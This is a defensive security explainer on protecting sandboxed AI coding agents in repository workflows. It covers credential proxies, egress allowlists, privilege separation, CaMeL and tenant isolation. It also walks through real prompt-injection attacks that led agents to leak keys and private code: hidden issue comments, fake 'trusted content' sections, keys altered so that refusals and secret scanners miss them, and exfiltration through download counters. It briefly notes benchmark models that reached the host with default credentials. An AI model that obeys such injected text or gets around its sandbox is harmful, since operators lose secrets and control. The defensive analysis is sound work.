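An attacker can also reach other systems without breaking the sandbox boundary. During the development of SandboxEscapeBench, models twice logged in to the surrounding machine over the network with its default credentials, instead of finding the weakness they were meant to find. gVisor's *Security Model* warns that an attacker can get out through a vulnerable service that the sandbox can contact, and concludes that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture." Removing the default credentials stopped these logins, which a stronger kernel boundary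 wouldn't have done.

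## Why do secrets leak from sandboxed agents, and how can they be kept out of reach?

Repository jobs usually give an agent secrets as environment variables, which are named values that a process receives at startup and normally passes to every program it launches. On Linux, a process can usually also read the variables of other processes running under the same account. An agent that can run commands or open arbitrary files may therefore find the model key and the repository token without escaping its sandbox.

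An outsider who can inject text into an agent's input can steal a secret if the agent has access to it and has a connection whose effects the outsider can observe. These three conditions are known as the lethal trifecta. In 2026, researchers found the last two in several widely used agents, including some whose makers had built defences against this kind of theft.

### Comment and Control

Guan (2026) showed in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* that prompt injection could make three companies' agents publish their own credentials. The attacker wrote instructions in a GitHub issue or pull request and read the stolen secret in whatever the agent posted back. The name plays on "command and control", because the attacker used GitHub in place of the server an attacker would normally use to direct hijacked machines. Guan found the first case alone and the other two with Zhengyu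 Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University.

| | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | GitHub Copilot agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal task | Checks pull requests for vulnerabilities | Responds to issues | Turns an assigned issue into a pull request |
| Attacker's input | Pull request title | Issue title and comments | Hidden comment in the issue's body |
| What starts the run | The pull request | The issue or comment | A person assigning the issue to Copilot |
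| What leaked | Anthropic key and GitHub token | Gemini key | Four credentials, including GitHub and Copilot tokens |
| Where it appeared | Review comment and job log | Public issue comment | A file in Copilot's pull request |
| Bounty | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |

Anthropic's action pasted the pull request's title straight into the prompt, put no limits on the agent's tools, and let every command inherit the job's variables. Claude then reported the credentials as a security finding. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) adds that the attacker could then change the title back to something ordinary and close the pull request. With Gemini, the researchers added a fake "trusted content" section after the real material, which overrode the agent's safety instructions.

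GitHub's rules for forks limit the attack on Anthropic's action, though Guan notes that some projects give secrets to strangers' pull requests anyway. The Gemini attack came through an issue, where the fork rules don't apply.

The vendors mostly made narrow repairs. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10, blocked the one command that Guan had used to list processes, and warned in its documentation that the action should only review trusted pull requests. Guan replied that another ordinary command reveals the same information. He told SecurityWeek that he hadn't attempted a full attack on the repaired version, so the bypass is plausible but not demonstrated (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*). Google added more warnings to the system prompt but didn't change the agent's tools.

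GitHub first closed the Copilot report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan then showed from Copilot's code that GitHub had tried to prevent this leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid him in March 2026. It called the exposure a known consequence of the current design and said it was looking for ways to restrict the exposure further.

None of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, the public identifier that security scanners use to recognise a flaw. Users who had pinned their workflow to an old version might therefore never learn that it was vulnerable. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* points out that no established way exists to disclose prompt injection flaws, which arise partly from the model's behaviour. That's a reasonable excuse when a model follows a bad instruction, but a weaker one for Copilot,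 where ordinary software defences failed.

### Why Copilot's three extra defences failed

All three agents had some protection in the model and the prompt. GitHub had added three more layers to Copilot, each of which relied on a false assumption.

The first was environment filtering, in which Copilot removes sensitive variables from a command's environment before running it. GitHub assumed that a command could read only its own variables, but the harness and a tool server running beside it kept the full set, and the command could inspect both. The four credentials came from the tool server.

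The second layer was secret scanning, which checks a change for credentials before Copilot sends it to GitHub. The scanner looks for known patterns, such as the characters that begin every GitHub token, so it missed a stolen token whose text had been re-encoded in a simple way.

The last defense was a network firewall with a list of approved destinations. GitHub is on that list because Copilot has to send its work there. The firewall treated approved destinations as safe, but anyone can read what Copilot sends to a public project. Copilot sent the credentials out in a 158-kilobyte file, as part of a normal pull request.

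The attack also needed a person to assign the issue, so Guan hid the instructions in an HTML comment where that person wouldn't see them. Either GitHub added its filter for such comments later or Guan's text got past it. A working filter would make the attack easier to notice, but it wouldn't fix any of the three layers.

### Tools that run outside the sandbox

Anthropic's main GitHub action had a similar gap. When outsiders could trigger the action, it ran shell commands in a bubblewrap sandbox with the secrets removed from the environment. But Microsoft's threat intelligence team found that the file-reading tool ran inside the harness process, which still had the secrets. An injected instruction could make the agent read the model key from the harness's process information. The instruction also had the agent alter the key slightly, which kept Claude from refusing to print it and GitHub's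 secret scanner from detecting it.

Microsoft reported this on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it six days later by blocking the tool from reading the sensitive process files. In tests by Isbarov and colleagues, Google's harness exposed its model key in a similar way.

Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such weaknesses on a large scale in *Comment and Control*, which shares its name and some of its authors with Guan's disclosure. Their system, JAW, copies a workflow into a private test repository with fake secrets. It works out which events start the agent, records how the outsider's text appears in the prompt, and tests what each tool can do. A language model then uses this information to write and revise attacks.

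JAW hijacked 4,174 of the 112,568 GitHub workflows in the collection, or 3.7%. The collection apparently includes workflows without agents, so the share among agent workflows would be higher. But the researchers supplied the secrets and permissions for the test copies, and some of the real projects may give their agents less to steal.

In the paper's tests of nine combinations of action and model, JAW needed an average of 1.0 to 2.3 attempts to get the model to misuse a tool on sensitive data, and 2.3 to 6.0 to get past the limits in the harness's code as well. Two other automated attack methods, which had no information about those limits, never got past them in the two workflows where they were strong. So partial restrictions stop attackers who haven't studied them, but studying them lets an attacker get through after a few more attempts. The models were mostly from 2025, and newer ones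 might take more attempts to exploit.

Fendley and colleagues kept finding the same gaps in defenses. A list of allowed commands may include one that can read the secret, a filter may cover only the processes the agent starts, and a sandbox may isolate files but leave open a way to send data out.

### A sandbox that starts too late

In August 2026, Novee Security presented flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the Black Hat conference. According to Thai Red Cross' *Claude Code และ Gemini CLI มีช่องโหว่ที่ทำให้ GitHub Issue สามารถเข้าถึงความลับของ CI Workflow ได้* (2026), Novee tested the agents in the configurations their makers ship.

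The flaw in Gemini CLI, CVE-2026-12537, was in the code that launches the sandbox. Gemini CLI can run its agent in a container, and its launcher read a settings file from the project directory while preparing the command to start one. The launcher didn't neutralise the file's contents properly, so an attacker could craft a file that ran code directly on the runner before the container existed. SecurityWeek reported that the attack involved no prompt injection or decision by the model. A more resistant model would therefore not have prevented it, and neither would a stronger container.

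INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), the entry in the Spanish national cybersecurity institute's database, rates the flaw's severity at 10.0, the maximum, on the newest scale and 7.8 on the older one. Google fixed it in version 0.39.1 of Gemini CLI and version 0.1.22 of the GitHub action. The same release closed a related gap by applying the list of allowed tools even in the mode that runs everything without confirmation, according to Google's explanation quoted in The Hacker News (2026). Google warned that workflows that relied on the old behaviour might fail silently.

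The general fix is to choose every setting that affects the sandbox before the contributor's files are present, or to take those settings only from the protected branch. If the launcher must read anything from the project, it should do so inside a sandbox that is already running.

### An approved site that leaks without accepting uploads

Novee found a vulnerability in Claude Code, CVE-2026-54316, that could leak secrets through a website the agent was allowed to contact. According to the Thai Red Cross bulletin, the channel was Hugging Face's public download counter. Each download raises a count that anyone can look up, so a secret can be encoded in the pattern of downloads. An API key is only about a hundred characters long, so even a very slow channel can leak one.

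This leak is harder to prevent than Copilot's. Copilot's firewall approved a site where the agent could upload files, so a rule against uploads to public places would have stopped the leak. Hugging Face's counter changes when the agent downloads files, which is what operators approve the site for. Anthropic fixed the flaw, though eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that this took more than one patch. But other sites also publish statistics about their visitors, and nobody can check all of them.

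It therefore seems safer to assume that secrets could leak through any approved destination, and to focus on keeping them out of the agent's reach.

### Taking the secrets out

The operator can start by removing every secret that the task doesn't need. An agent that summarises issues doesn't need a token with write access, and one that reviews code doesn't need the key for publishing packages. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that even read-only access to a project can expose secrets stored in its files. It lists common files to check, including local settings and files that hold Git passwords, cloud keys or package registry tokens. Copying only the required source files into the sandbox keeps most of these out.

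Some secrets are hard to remove because the agent's work depends on them. It can't call the model without a model key, and it may need a token to fetch private code or post a review. For these, the operator can use a credential proxy, a process outside the sandbox that adds the secret to approved requests so that the agent never holds it.

The proxy has to run somewhere the agent can't inspect. If it runs under the same account on the same runner, with no boundary between them, the agent may be able to read the key from the proxy's memory or variables, much as Guan's attack read credentials from Copilot's tool server. Anthropic suggests putting the agent in a container or virtual machine with no outside network connection and giving it a single local channel to a proxy on the host, so that programs can't reach the network by bypassing the proxy.

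Model calls are the easiest to handle. Claude Code has a setting that sends its model requests to a different address, such as the local proxy's. The proxy receives the requests unencrypted, adds the key, and forwards them over an encrypted connection. This setup would also have limited the damage from CVE-2026-21852, a flaw that let a project redirect Claude Code's requests to an attacker, because the requests would have carried no real key.

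Other services take more work. A program that contacts GitHub or a package registry normally encrypts its traffic all the way to that service, so an ordinary proxy sees which site it is contacting but can't read the request or add a credential to it. Anthropic describes two solutions:

- **A custom tool.** The agent asks a service outside the sandbox to do something, such as fetch code from a Git repository, and that service makes the authenticated request. The proxy doesn't have to intercept encrypted traffic, but someone has to build a tool for each service.
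- **A proxy that decrypts traffic.** The operator installs the proxy's own certificate in the sandbox, so programs there accept the proxy in place of the real site. The proxy decrypts each request, checks it, adds the credential and encrypts it again. This works for any web-based service, but the certificates need managing, and some programs ignore proxy settings or refuse unfamiliar certificates.

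Keeping credentials in a single proxy makes them easier to protect and replace, and gives the operator one log of their use. It also makes the proxy a more valuable target. The risk is modest if the proxy holds only one project's token, but a proxy that holds every customer's keys needs protection at least as strong as the sandboxes.

### One request through the proxy

Suppose an agent has reviewed pull request 41 and needs to post its findings as a comment. Its sandbox's only network connection is to a decrypting proxy.

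1. The agent's tool sends the comment towards GitHub without a token. The request can only travel through the proxy.
2. The proxy identifies the run from the channel the request arrived on, and looks up that run's policy. This run may read the project and post one comment on pull request 41.
3. It decrypts the request and compares the site, the kind of request, the pull request number and the length of the comment with the policy.
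4. It deletes any credential that the sandbox put in the request, adds the project's token and opens its own encrypted connection to GitHub.
5. GitHub posts the comment. The proxy records the request and passes GitHub's answer back without the token.

An injected instruction can't make the agent print its GitHub token, because the proxy holds it. But the agent can still send requests through the proxy that use the token. If the policy allowed all requests to GitHub, the agent could approve the pull request, edit someone else's issue or delete a branch, and the proxy would add the token each time. The proxy would then be a confused deputy, letting the attacker use the token without stealing it.

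So the checks in step 3 are as important as hiding the credential, and they must be designed for the specific service. GitHub, for example, has one interface in which each operation has its own address and another, GraphQL, in which all reads and writes go to the same address and differ only in the body of the request. A proxy that checks only the address and the kind of request can't tell a harmless GraphQL query from a deletion. It must either interpret the body or block GraphQL.

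The proxy's policy also has to come from outside the sandbox. If the agent can tell the proxy which pull request it is working on, an attacker who controls the agent can name a different one.

### Limiting what a token can do

Proxies have bugs, and some tools won't work without a real token in the sandbox. In either case, the operator can limit the damage from a leak by issuing a token that covers one repository, permits few operations and expires soon.

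GitHub gives each job a repository token that stops working when the job ends, and the workflow's author can reduce its permissions. An app can also request a token that expires after an hour and is limited to selected repositories and permissions. Model keys usually don't expire like this, so the Anthropic and Gemini keys in Guan's tests might have kept working until somebody noticed and replaced them.

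Giving a token a short lifetime helps most when an attacker finds it long after the run, for example in an old job log. It helps much less against an attack during the run, because a program watching for the comment where the agent posts the token can use it within seconds.

The available permissions are often broader than the task. GitHub's permission to label issues also allows editing them, as RyotaK pointed out, so no token can authorise only labelling. An operator who wants that restriction has to enforce it in the proxy. The token's limits are still useful, because they apply even if the proxy wrongly allows a request.

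Microsoft recommends using a separate key for each workflow and environment. It also recommends setting up alerts at the provider for new network addresses, sudden increases in traffic and calls to services the workflow has never used. Separate keys make those alerts more useful, because a single workflow uses its key in a fairly predictable way. They also make it possible to replace a stolen key without interrupting everything else.

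### Restricting where the agent can connect

An egress allowlist lists the only network destinations a sandbox may contact. It blocks the simplest theft, in which the agent sends a secret straight to the attacker's server, and can stop a setup script from downloading an attack from a site not on the list.

Copilot's firewall works this way and is on by default. It always allows the hosts Copilot uses to communicate with GitHub. A recommended list, also on by default, adds common sources of operating system packages, containers and programming libraries, as well as certificate authorities and browser download sites. Administrators can add a domain, which includes its subdomains, or a web address, which covers only the pages beneath it. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot lists the address and the command responsible in the pull request, so the reviewer may notice an attempted theft.

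GitHub documents several limits:

- The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool. It doesn't cover MCP servers or the setup steps that run before the agent begins.
- It works only inside the GitHub Actions environment.
- Sophisticated attacks may get around it, so GitHub advises against treating it as a comprehensive security solution.

Setup steps run with an open network, which could matter a lot if they install packages that a contributor chose, because the packages' installation scripts would have network access too. Operators can avoid this by installing only the packages listed in the protected branch.

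Even a firewall that covers every process may fail to detect a request's real destination. Anthropic's sandbox runtime allows or blocks each connection based on the site name the program gives, and by default it doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox might use domain fronting, in which a program names an approved site when it opens the connection but asks for a different site inside the encrypted request. This can work when both sites use the same hosting network. A decrypting proxy can compare the two names and reject the request if they don't match.

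Filtering traffic by domain name is also too coarse for most of the sites a coding agent needs. A package registry lets people publish as well as download, and GitHub hosts the attacker's repositories alongside the operator's. The operator can narrow the rules step by step, but each step still leaves some way for secrets to leak.

| What the rule checks | Example | What can still carry data out |
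|---|---|---|
| Domain | Anything on GitHub | A commit or comment in any repository the agent can write to |
| Domain and path | Only this project's pages | Public comments and pull requests in the project |
| Domain, path and method | Downloads only | Patterns in what the agent requests, such as Hugging Face's download counts |
| Domain, path, method and account | Model calls, with the operator's key only | Whatever the operator's own account can publish or share |

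A web request's method is the type of action requested, such as reading a page or submitting data. A rule that allows only reading stops the agent from uploading a file, but the agent can still send a short message to whoever runs the site by putting it in the web address.

The account a request uses matters because an attacker can supply their own. If the sandbox is allowed to contact a model provider that also stores customers' files, injected text could give the agent a key to the attacker's account and tell it to save the project's private code there. The site and the method would both look normal. A proxy prevents this if it removes every credential that comes from the sandbox and adds only the operator's, as in step 4 of the example.

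The operator can avoid most of these problems for packages by keeping a private copy of approved packages and blocking the sandbox's access to the public registries. If the operator fills the copy in advance, the agent's requests never reach a public counter. But the agent can't try a new library until somebody adds it, which would be a nuisance in active development but is probably acceptable for reviewing strangers' pull requests.

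Neither a proxy nor an allowlist can evaluate the meaning of an approved message. An agent that can read private code and post public comments can put some of that code in a comment while using an approved account, method and address. The proxy can limit the comment's length and search it for known secrets, but Guan and Microsoft both got past such searches by changing how the secret was written. Keeping private material away from an agent that posts publicly is more reliable. If the agent needs to read private material and post publicly, the operator can restrict it to proposing comments as staged writes, which a separate job checks before they become public.

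## Can the agent that reads outsiders' text be denied the power to act on it?

Privilege separation divides a system so that the part most exposed to attack has the least authority. In a coding agent built this way, the model that reads an outsider's text can't change anything itself. It can only send requests to a second component, which holds the credentials and accepts a few narrow kinds of request. A simple example is an issue-sorting agent that can only choose labels from a fixed list.

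This works only if the second component treats every request as if an attacker had written it. The scripts that pasted a model's answer into a shell command also had two components, but the one with authority trusted the model's output. Preventing the agent from changing anything isn't enough either, because it may still be able to read things that outsiders shouldn't see.

### How GitHub Agentic Workflows divides a job

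GitHub Agentic Workflows, launched in 2026, lets maintainers write a file that describes an automated agent job in plain language. Settings at the top of the file control what the agent may read and change, and a compiler turns the file into a GitHub workflow. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, the designers assume the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will abuse the channels it is allowed to use.

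The agent therefore runs in its own container with read-only access to GitHub. Three trusted containers control its connections: a firewall with an egress allowlist, a credential proxy for model calls, and a gateway that starts the agent's tool servers and holds their credentials. GitHub's *Security Architecture* acknowledges that a flaw in the firewall, the gateway or the kernel could undo the protections that depend on them. It also warns that the model proxy doesn't authenticate its callers, so a hostile program in the agent's container could probably make model calls at the operator's expense.

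A coding agent also needs compilers and other tools from the runner. GitHub gives the agent read-only access to the runner's files and covers selected folders with empty ones. This avoids installing everything twice, but it protects only the secrets in the covered folders.

To post a comment, the agent calls a tool that only records the request in a file. After the agent has finished, a separate job with its own permissions checks and applies this staged write.

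### One issue from trigger to comment

Suppose a stranger reports that an app crashes when it imports a large file. The project has a triage workflow that is allowed to add labels and post one comment.

1. **Starting the run.** According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, only people with write access can start a workflow by default. The maintainer has to open this one to everybody, or it would ignore the report. The design then assumes that the later stages can cope with a hostile author.
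2. **Filtering the input.** GitHub's software disables mentions of other users, neutralises HTML tags, removes links to unapproved sites and cuts off very long text. This assumes that dangerous text looks unusual. A polite request in plain English gets through unchanged.
3. **Running the agent.** The model reads the report, searches the code and decides that it needs to know the size of the file. This stage assumes that the containers hold, and that the maintainer hasn't given the agent more read access than it should have.
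4. **Staging the writes.** The agent requests a label and a comment. A tool server checks that each request has the right fields and records it. The agent receives a message of success, although nothing has appeared on GitHub yet. This assumes that the agent can't reach the credentials of the job that will post the comment.
5. **Looking for threats.** A second model examines the recorded requests for signs of an attack. This assumes that it will recognise text written to deceive a model.
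6. **Applying the writes.** A job with permission to edit issues checks the requests against the maintainer's limits, adds the label and posts the comment with a link to the run. This assumes that the limits rule out everything harmful, because the job can't judge whether the comment is appropriate.

### Filtering by author

Maintainers can also hide content according to who wrote it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, describes a ranking of everything an agent might read:

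| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and code on the default branch |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Content from contributors, including first-time ones |
| None | Content from anonymous users and new users with no history |
| Blocked | Content from accounts the maintainer has banned |

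The maintainer sets a minimum level, and a filter keeps anything below it from reaching the agent. Rephrasing an attack doesn't get it past the filter, because the filter ignores the wording.

The filter suits an agent that refactors code, because that agent can work entirely from merged material. It suits triage less well. GitHub Next suggests the "unapproved" level for triage, but at that level the agent won't see crash reports from people with no history with the project. A patient attacker could probably reach that level by getting a small correction accepted.

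A maintainer can promote an individual issue with a label or an emoji reaction. This requires a person to act, although reacting takes less time than answering the issue. If the triage agent can add labels, the maintainer should exclude the ones that promote issues. The filter also can't detect a stolen account, so an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account gets that maintainer's level.

### What the writing job checks

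The job that applies staged writes is ordinary software, so its rules apply regardless of what the model outputs. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires the job to check each request's structure and the number of requests, sanitize the text, filter links, verify the target repository and resolve any references before it contacts GitHub. If the agent requests more changes of one type than the maintainer allowed, the job rejects the batch. The job writes only to the workflow's own repository unless the maintainer lists others.

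By default, a comment also goes to the issue that started the run, and the job takes that issue's number from GitHub's record of the event. The agent can choose a different issue only if the maintainer explicitly allows any target. Google's example workflow for labelling issues had no similar check.

Code changes are harder to separate than comments. Preparing a pull request means running Git on files the agent has edited, and the tool server that runs Git holds a GitHub token. The agent could plant Git settings that make the server run a program or treat one repository as another. GitHub reduces this risk by reading the settings without starting other programs and by checking the destination against the maintainer's list, but it concedes that the agent still controls the content that gets pushed.

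The threat detector also checks the meaning of the proposed writes. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, it looks for prompt injection, leaked credentials and malicious code changes, and blocks all the writes if it finds any. It can't write to the repository, so an attacker who fools it can only get the proposed writes approved. But it runs on the same model as the agent unless the maintainer picks another, and text that has misled a model once may well mislead it again.

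The detector is supposed to stop the workflow if it fails to run, but it also has a mode that only warns. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a code change in the Agentic Workflows project itself, shows this mode in use. The detector produced no result, but the workflow still opened a pull request, with a notice that a person must review it. A maintainer who relies on detection should check that it is set to block.

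### GitLost

In July 2026, Noma Security disclosed GitLost, a leak through Agentic Workflows. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow in Noma's test started when someone assigned an issue. It read the issue's title and body and could reply with a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

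The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that the researchers opened a public issue that looked like a request from a sales executive and included a question about the README file (a project's introductory notes) in a private repository. The agent fetched that file and one from a public repository, then posted the contents of both in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails meant to prevent this, but adding a single linking word to the request made the model comply.

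The attacker needed no access to the organisation, but a person or automated process there had to assign the issue. GitHub's default check on who may start a run probably wouldn't have helped, because it would have applied to whoever assigned the issue, not the stranger who wrote it.

Limits on writing couldn't prevent this leak, because the agent stayed within them. It posted an allowed type of comment, no more times than allowed, on the issue that had started the run. The text contained no stolen key or suspicious link. The comment would also have passed the check on target repositories, because it went to the workflow's own repository. None of these checks covers where the comment's contents came from.

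Keeping credentials away from the agent wouldn't have helped either, because a tool server that holds the token can still be a confused deputy, fetching a private file on an outsider's instructions. The threat detector might have noticed the injection, but it might have missed the README, which is neither a credential nor a malicious code change.

### Product flaw or over-broad configuration?

Noma presents GitLost as a flaw in GitHub's product. Levi's *GitLost* calls it a critical vulnerability, as does SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*. GitHub's own threat model supports this view. It assumes that the agent is hostile, yet in Noma's test the last safeguard against a stranger reading a private file was that the agent's model might refuse. GitHub also knew about the gap, since GitHub Next had already written that Agentic Workflows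 tracked data from private repositories but didn't yet stop it from leaking to others. A year earlier, Willison had illustrated the lethal trifecta with a similar attack, which exposed the names of private repositories through GitHub's connector for agents.

Others blame the configuration, as Expert Insights does in the headline *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026). GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a workflow can't read other repositories by default, so a maintainer has to create a token with that access and add it to the workflow. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* (2026) argues that the agent did only what it was authorised to do. Microsoft (2026) had advised a month earlier that any workflow reading untrusted GitHub content is high-risk if it also has secrets, file-reading tools or a way to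 communicate externally.

An older version of GitHub's documentation describes a lockdown that automatically kept workflows in public repositories from reading private ones, which complicates both accounts. It's unclear whether this protection was active in Noma's test, had been switched off or didn't apply to that set-up.

The leak required the maintainer's token, so the configuration was unsafe. But the product accepted a token for private code and a tool for public comments in the same run, and few maintainers would realise that this combination lets a stranger request private files. The compiler already rejects other unsafe settings, so it could reject this one too.

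GitHub has since moved in that direction. According to The Next Web, it at first added no warning to its documentation and didn't respond to The Register, a technology news site. Forkast reports that GitHub later documented the vulnerable configuration but issued no security advisory or CVE number. On 12 July, six days after Noma's disclosure, GitHub merged a setting that lets operators opt out of protections against moving private data to public places, so the gateway's specification included those protections by then. It's unclear whether GitLost prompted them.

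By October 2026, GitHub's specification had the protections on by default. Its strict mode now rejects every opt-out, whereas in July it still accepted exemptions for named tool servers. Outside strict mode, an operator who opts out gets only a warning. GitHub rates the default policy as highly effective, but it is assessing its own draft.

### Matching read access to the audience

GitLost suggests a rule that doesn't depend on the model. Let $R$ be everything a run can read, $A$ everyone who can see any of its output, and $V(p)$ everything that person $p$ is already entitled to see. Now suppose that an attacker controls the agent completely. The writing job checks the form of a comment but not the origin of its contents, so anything in $R$ may reach anyone in $A$. The run can't disclose anything improperly if

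$$R \subseteq \bigcap_{p \in A} V(p)$$

So a run should be able to read only what every member of its audience may already see. A run that posts public comments should be able to read only public material. The workflow in Noma's test broke this rule even before the attack, because it could read private repositories.

The audience includes people who see the output indirectly, such as by reading job logs. A public repository's logs are usually public too, and GitHub lists them as a possible route for leaks.

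Sorting repositories into public and private isn't always enough. Suppose a company has one private repository for its payroll system and another that it shares with contractors. An agent that reads the payroll code and then posts a comment in the shared repository breaks the rule without publishing anything.

GitHub Next's design could handle this case, because it gives each private repository its own secrecy tag. An agent may read a repository only if the agent's label includes that repository's tag. It may write only to places whose labels include all of the agent's tags. The shared repository lacks the payroll tag, so an agent cleared to read the payroll code can't comment there. A public issue has no secrecy tags, so no agent cleared for private code can comment on it. This protection fails if the software labels a source wrongly or if some output bypasses the check.

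The rule prevents the public triage agent from checking whether a private branch already contains a fix for the reported crash, which a maintainer answering the report might know. The project could use a second run that reads both the report and the private branch, and writes only to an internal tracker whose readers can all see that branch. The stranger's text might still hijack the second run, but only people with access to the branch would see the output. A maintainer would then decide what to tell the stranger.

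### CaMeL

GitHub's agent reads an issue and decides freely what to look at next. Researchers have proposed stricter designs, in which untrusted text can't influence those decisions. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

Suppose a maintainer asks CaMeL to summarise the new crash report and save the summary in the project's internal tracker. A planning model is given only this request and writes a short program with three steps: fetch the report, extract a summary and save it. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. For the second step, it gives the report to another model that has no tools and can only return an answer. The planning model is never given the report or the summary.

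An instruction hidden in the report can distort the summary, but it can't add a step to the program. The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against a security policy before calling a tool.

CaMeL could have stopped GitLost at two points. Its planning model wouldn't have received the question about the private README, so nothing would have prompted it to write a program that fetched the file. If a program did fetch the file for a legitimate purpose, a suitable policy would stop the interpreter from posting the text in a public comment.

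Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, which simulates tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. An earlier version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens in a typical task.

AgentDojo's poor record of predicting attacks on GitHub matters less here, because CaMeL's security comes from its interpreter's rules, not from a low attack rate in a simulator. But the drop in completed tasks was measured on office work and could be much larger for programming.

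The guarantee also has limits. Somebody has to write the security policies, and a loose policy permits leaks. The interpreter can't detect a misleading summary. Information can also escape through side channels. For instance, if the number of web requests a program makes depends on a secret such as a key, someone who counts the requests could learn about the secret.

### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the similar principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The paper describes six ways to achieve this. The repository examples in the table were added here to show how each might apply.

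| Pattern | How it limits the model | Possible use in a repository |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | It picks from a fixed list of actions and doesn't see the results | Choosing one label for an issue |
| Plan-then-execute | It fixes the steps before reading anything untrusted | Saving a weekly digest of new issues |
| Map-reduce | A separate call handles each untrusted item and returns a restricted answer | Counting how many issues report a crash |
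| Dual model | One model reads without tools, while another uses tools without seeing the text | Storing a summary that the planning model never reads |
| Code-then-execute | It writes a program in advance, which ordinary software then runs | The tracker task, as CaMeL would do it |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the request once the model has turned it into a narrow query | Answering a question from the results of a documentation search |

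The patterns differ mainly in how much freedom they leave the agent. An action selector is very hard to misuse but can do only what its designer foresaw. Plan-then-execute allows longer jobs, though an attacker may still control the contents of each step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss these trade-offs through ten case studies, but they don't measure how many tasks each pattern would prevent an agent from completing.

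GitHub's 2026 integrity filter for repository agents builds on information flow control, an established method of labelling data and restricting where it can go. It labels whole objects, such as an issue or a comment. Unlike CaMeL, it doesn't fix the agent's plan in advance, so it is easier to fit around existing coding agents, which can keep working in their usual loop.

### Why open-ended coding doesn't fit

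Most of these patterns require a plan made before the agent reads anything untrusted. This works for posting a digest, but debugging rarely allows it. To repair a crash, an agent runs the program, reads the error, opens the file named in the error and perhaps discovers that the fault is in a package. Each result determines the next step. If a stranger supplied the code or the file that causes the crash, each of those results may contain the stranger's text.

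The planner could write a program that handles every possible error, but it would have to foresee the bug. If it instead made a new plan after each result, it would have to learn something about that result, which would give the stranger back some influence. Telling the planner only a restricted answer, such as the number of the line that failed, is fairly safe but often not enough for it to work out a repair.

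Labels that mark text as untrusted also lose much of their value, because once the agent has read a stranger's function, everything it writes about that function depends on untrusted text. Blocking all such output prevents the agent from repairing the function, while allowing it also lets through whatever the stranger managed to put there.

In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe in their case study of a software engineering agent, a model without tools reads unfamiliar code and documentation and converts them into a strict description of the available functions, perhaps with names limited to 30 characters. The main agent sees only that description. An injection is unlikely to get through the conversion, but the agent loses the explanations and examples that programmers use to understand a library. It also couldn't review a stranger's pull request this way, since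 a review requires reading the code.

For open-ended work, it seems more practical to let the agent read and edit freely inside a sandbox that holds no secrets and only code its audience may see. The operator then treats the patch as a proposal from an outsider. The job that writes the patch to the repository can limit which files it changes, and in a test run in GitHub's project, such a limit blocked a push. This keeps the agent from changing workflow and instruction files, but it won't catch a backdoor in a file the agent was supposed to edit, so someone still has to review the code before merging it.

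## What must a service keep separate when it runs agents for many customers?

A hosted service runs agents for many tenants at once, usually on the same machines and often with the service's own credentials. It has to protect each tenant from the others as well as from outsiders.

The service should assume that any tenant may be an attacker, because it rarely knows who its tenants are. Some services give a free trial to anyone with a GitHub account. If one sign-up in 10,000 were malicious, a service with 10,000 tenants would have about a 63% chance of having at least one attacker, and a service with 50,000 would have over a 99% chance. Attackers also choose which services to join, so a service that handles valuable code will probably have a higher rate of malicious sign-ups.

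An honest tenant's agent can be hijacked, so checking customers more carefully wouldn't solve the problem. If a tenant uses the service to review strangers' pull requests, a stranger who takes over the agent can attack the service from inside that tenant's sandbox. This looks the same to the service as an attack by the tenant.

### What tenants can end up sharing

The control plane is the software that assigns jobs, starts sandboxes and issues credentials. Tenants inevitably share some of it and may share much more.

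| Shared part | What one tenant could do to another | How to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Break out through a shared kernel, or crash it | Give each job its own kernel, with a microVM or gVisor |
| Storage | Read or replace files from another tenant's job | Give each job its own disk and delete it afterwards |
| Caches | Plant a modified package or build result that another job uses | Keep one cache per tenant, or let only the service write to a shared one |
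| Network | Connect to another tenant's sandbox or the service's database | Block traffic between sandboxes and to internal systems |
| Credentials | Use a key that works for every tenant | Issue short-lived tokens for one job |
| Agent memory | Read another tenant's conversations or plant instructions in them | Limit each agent's permissions to its own tenant's memory |
| Logs | Read code or secrets that another tenant's job printed | Restrict each tenant to its own logs |
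| Control plane | Start, stop or redirect other tenants' jobs | Check the tenant's identity on every request |

Strong separation in one row doesn't make up for a gap in another. If all the microVMs share a writable cache, one tenant can use it to attack the others without leaving its own microVM.

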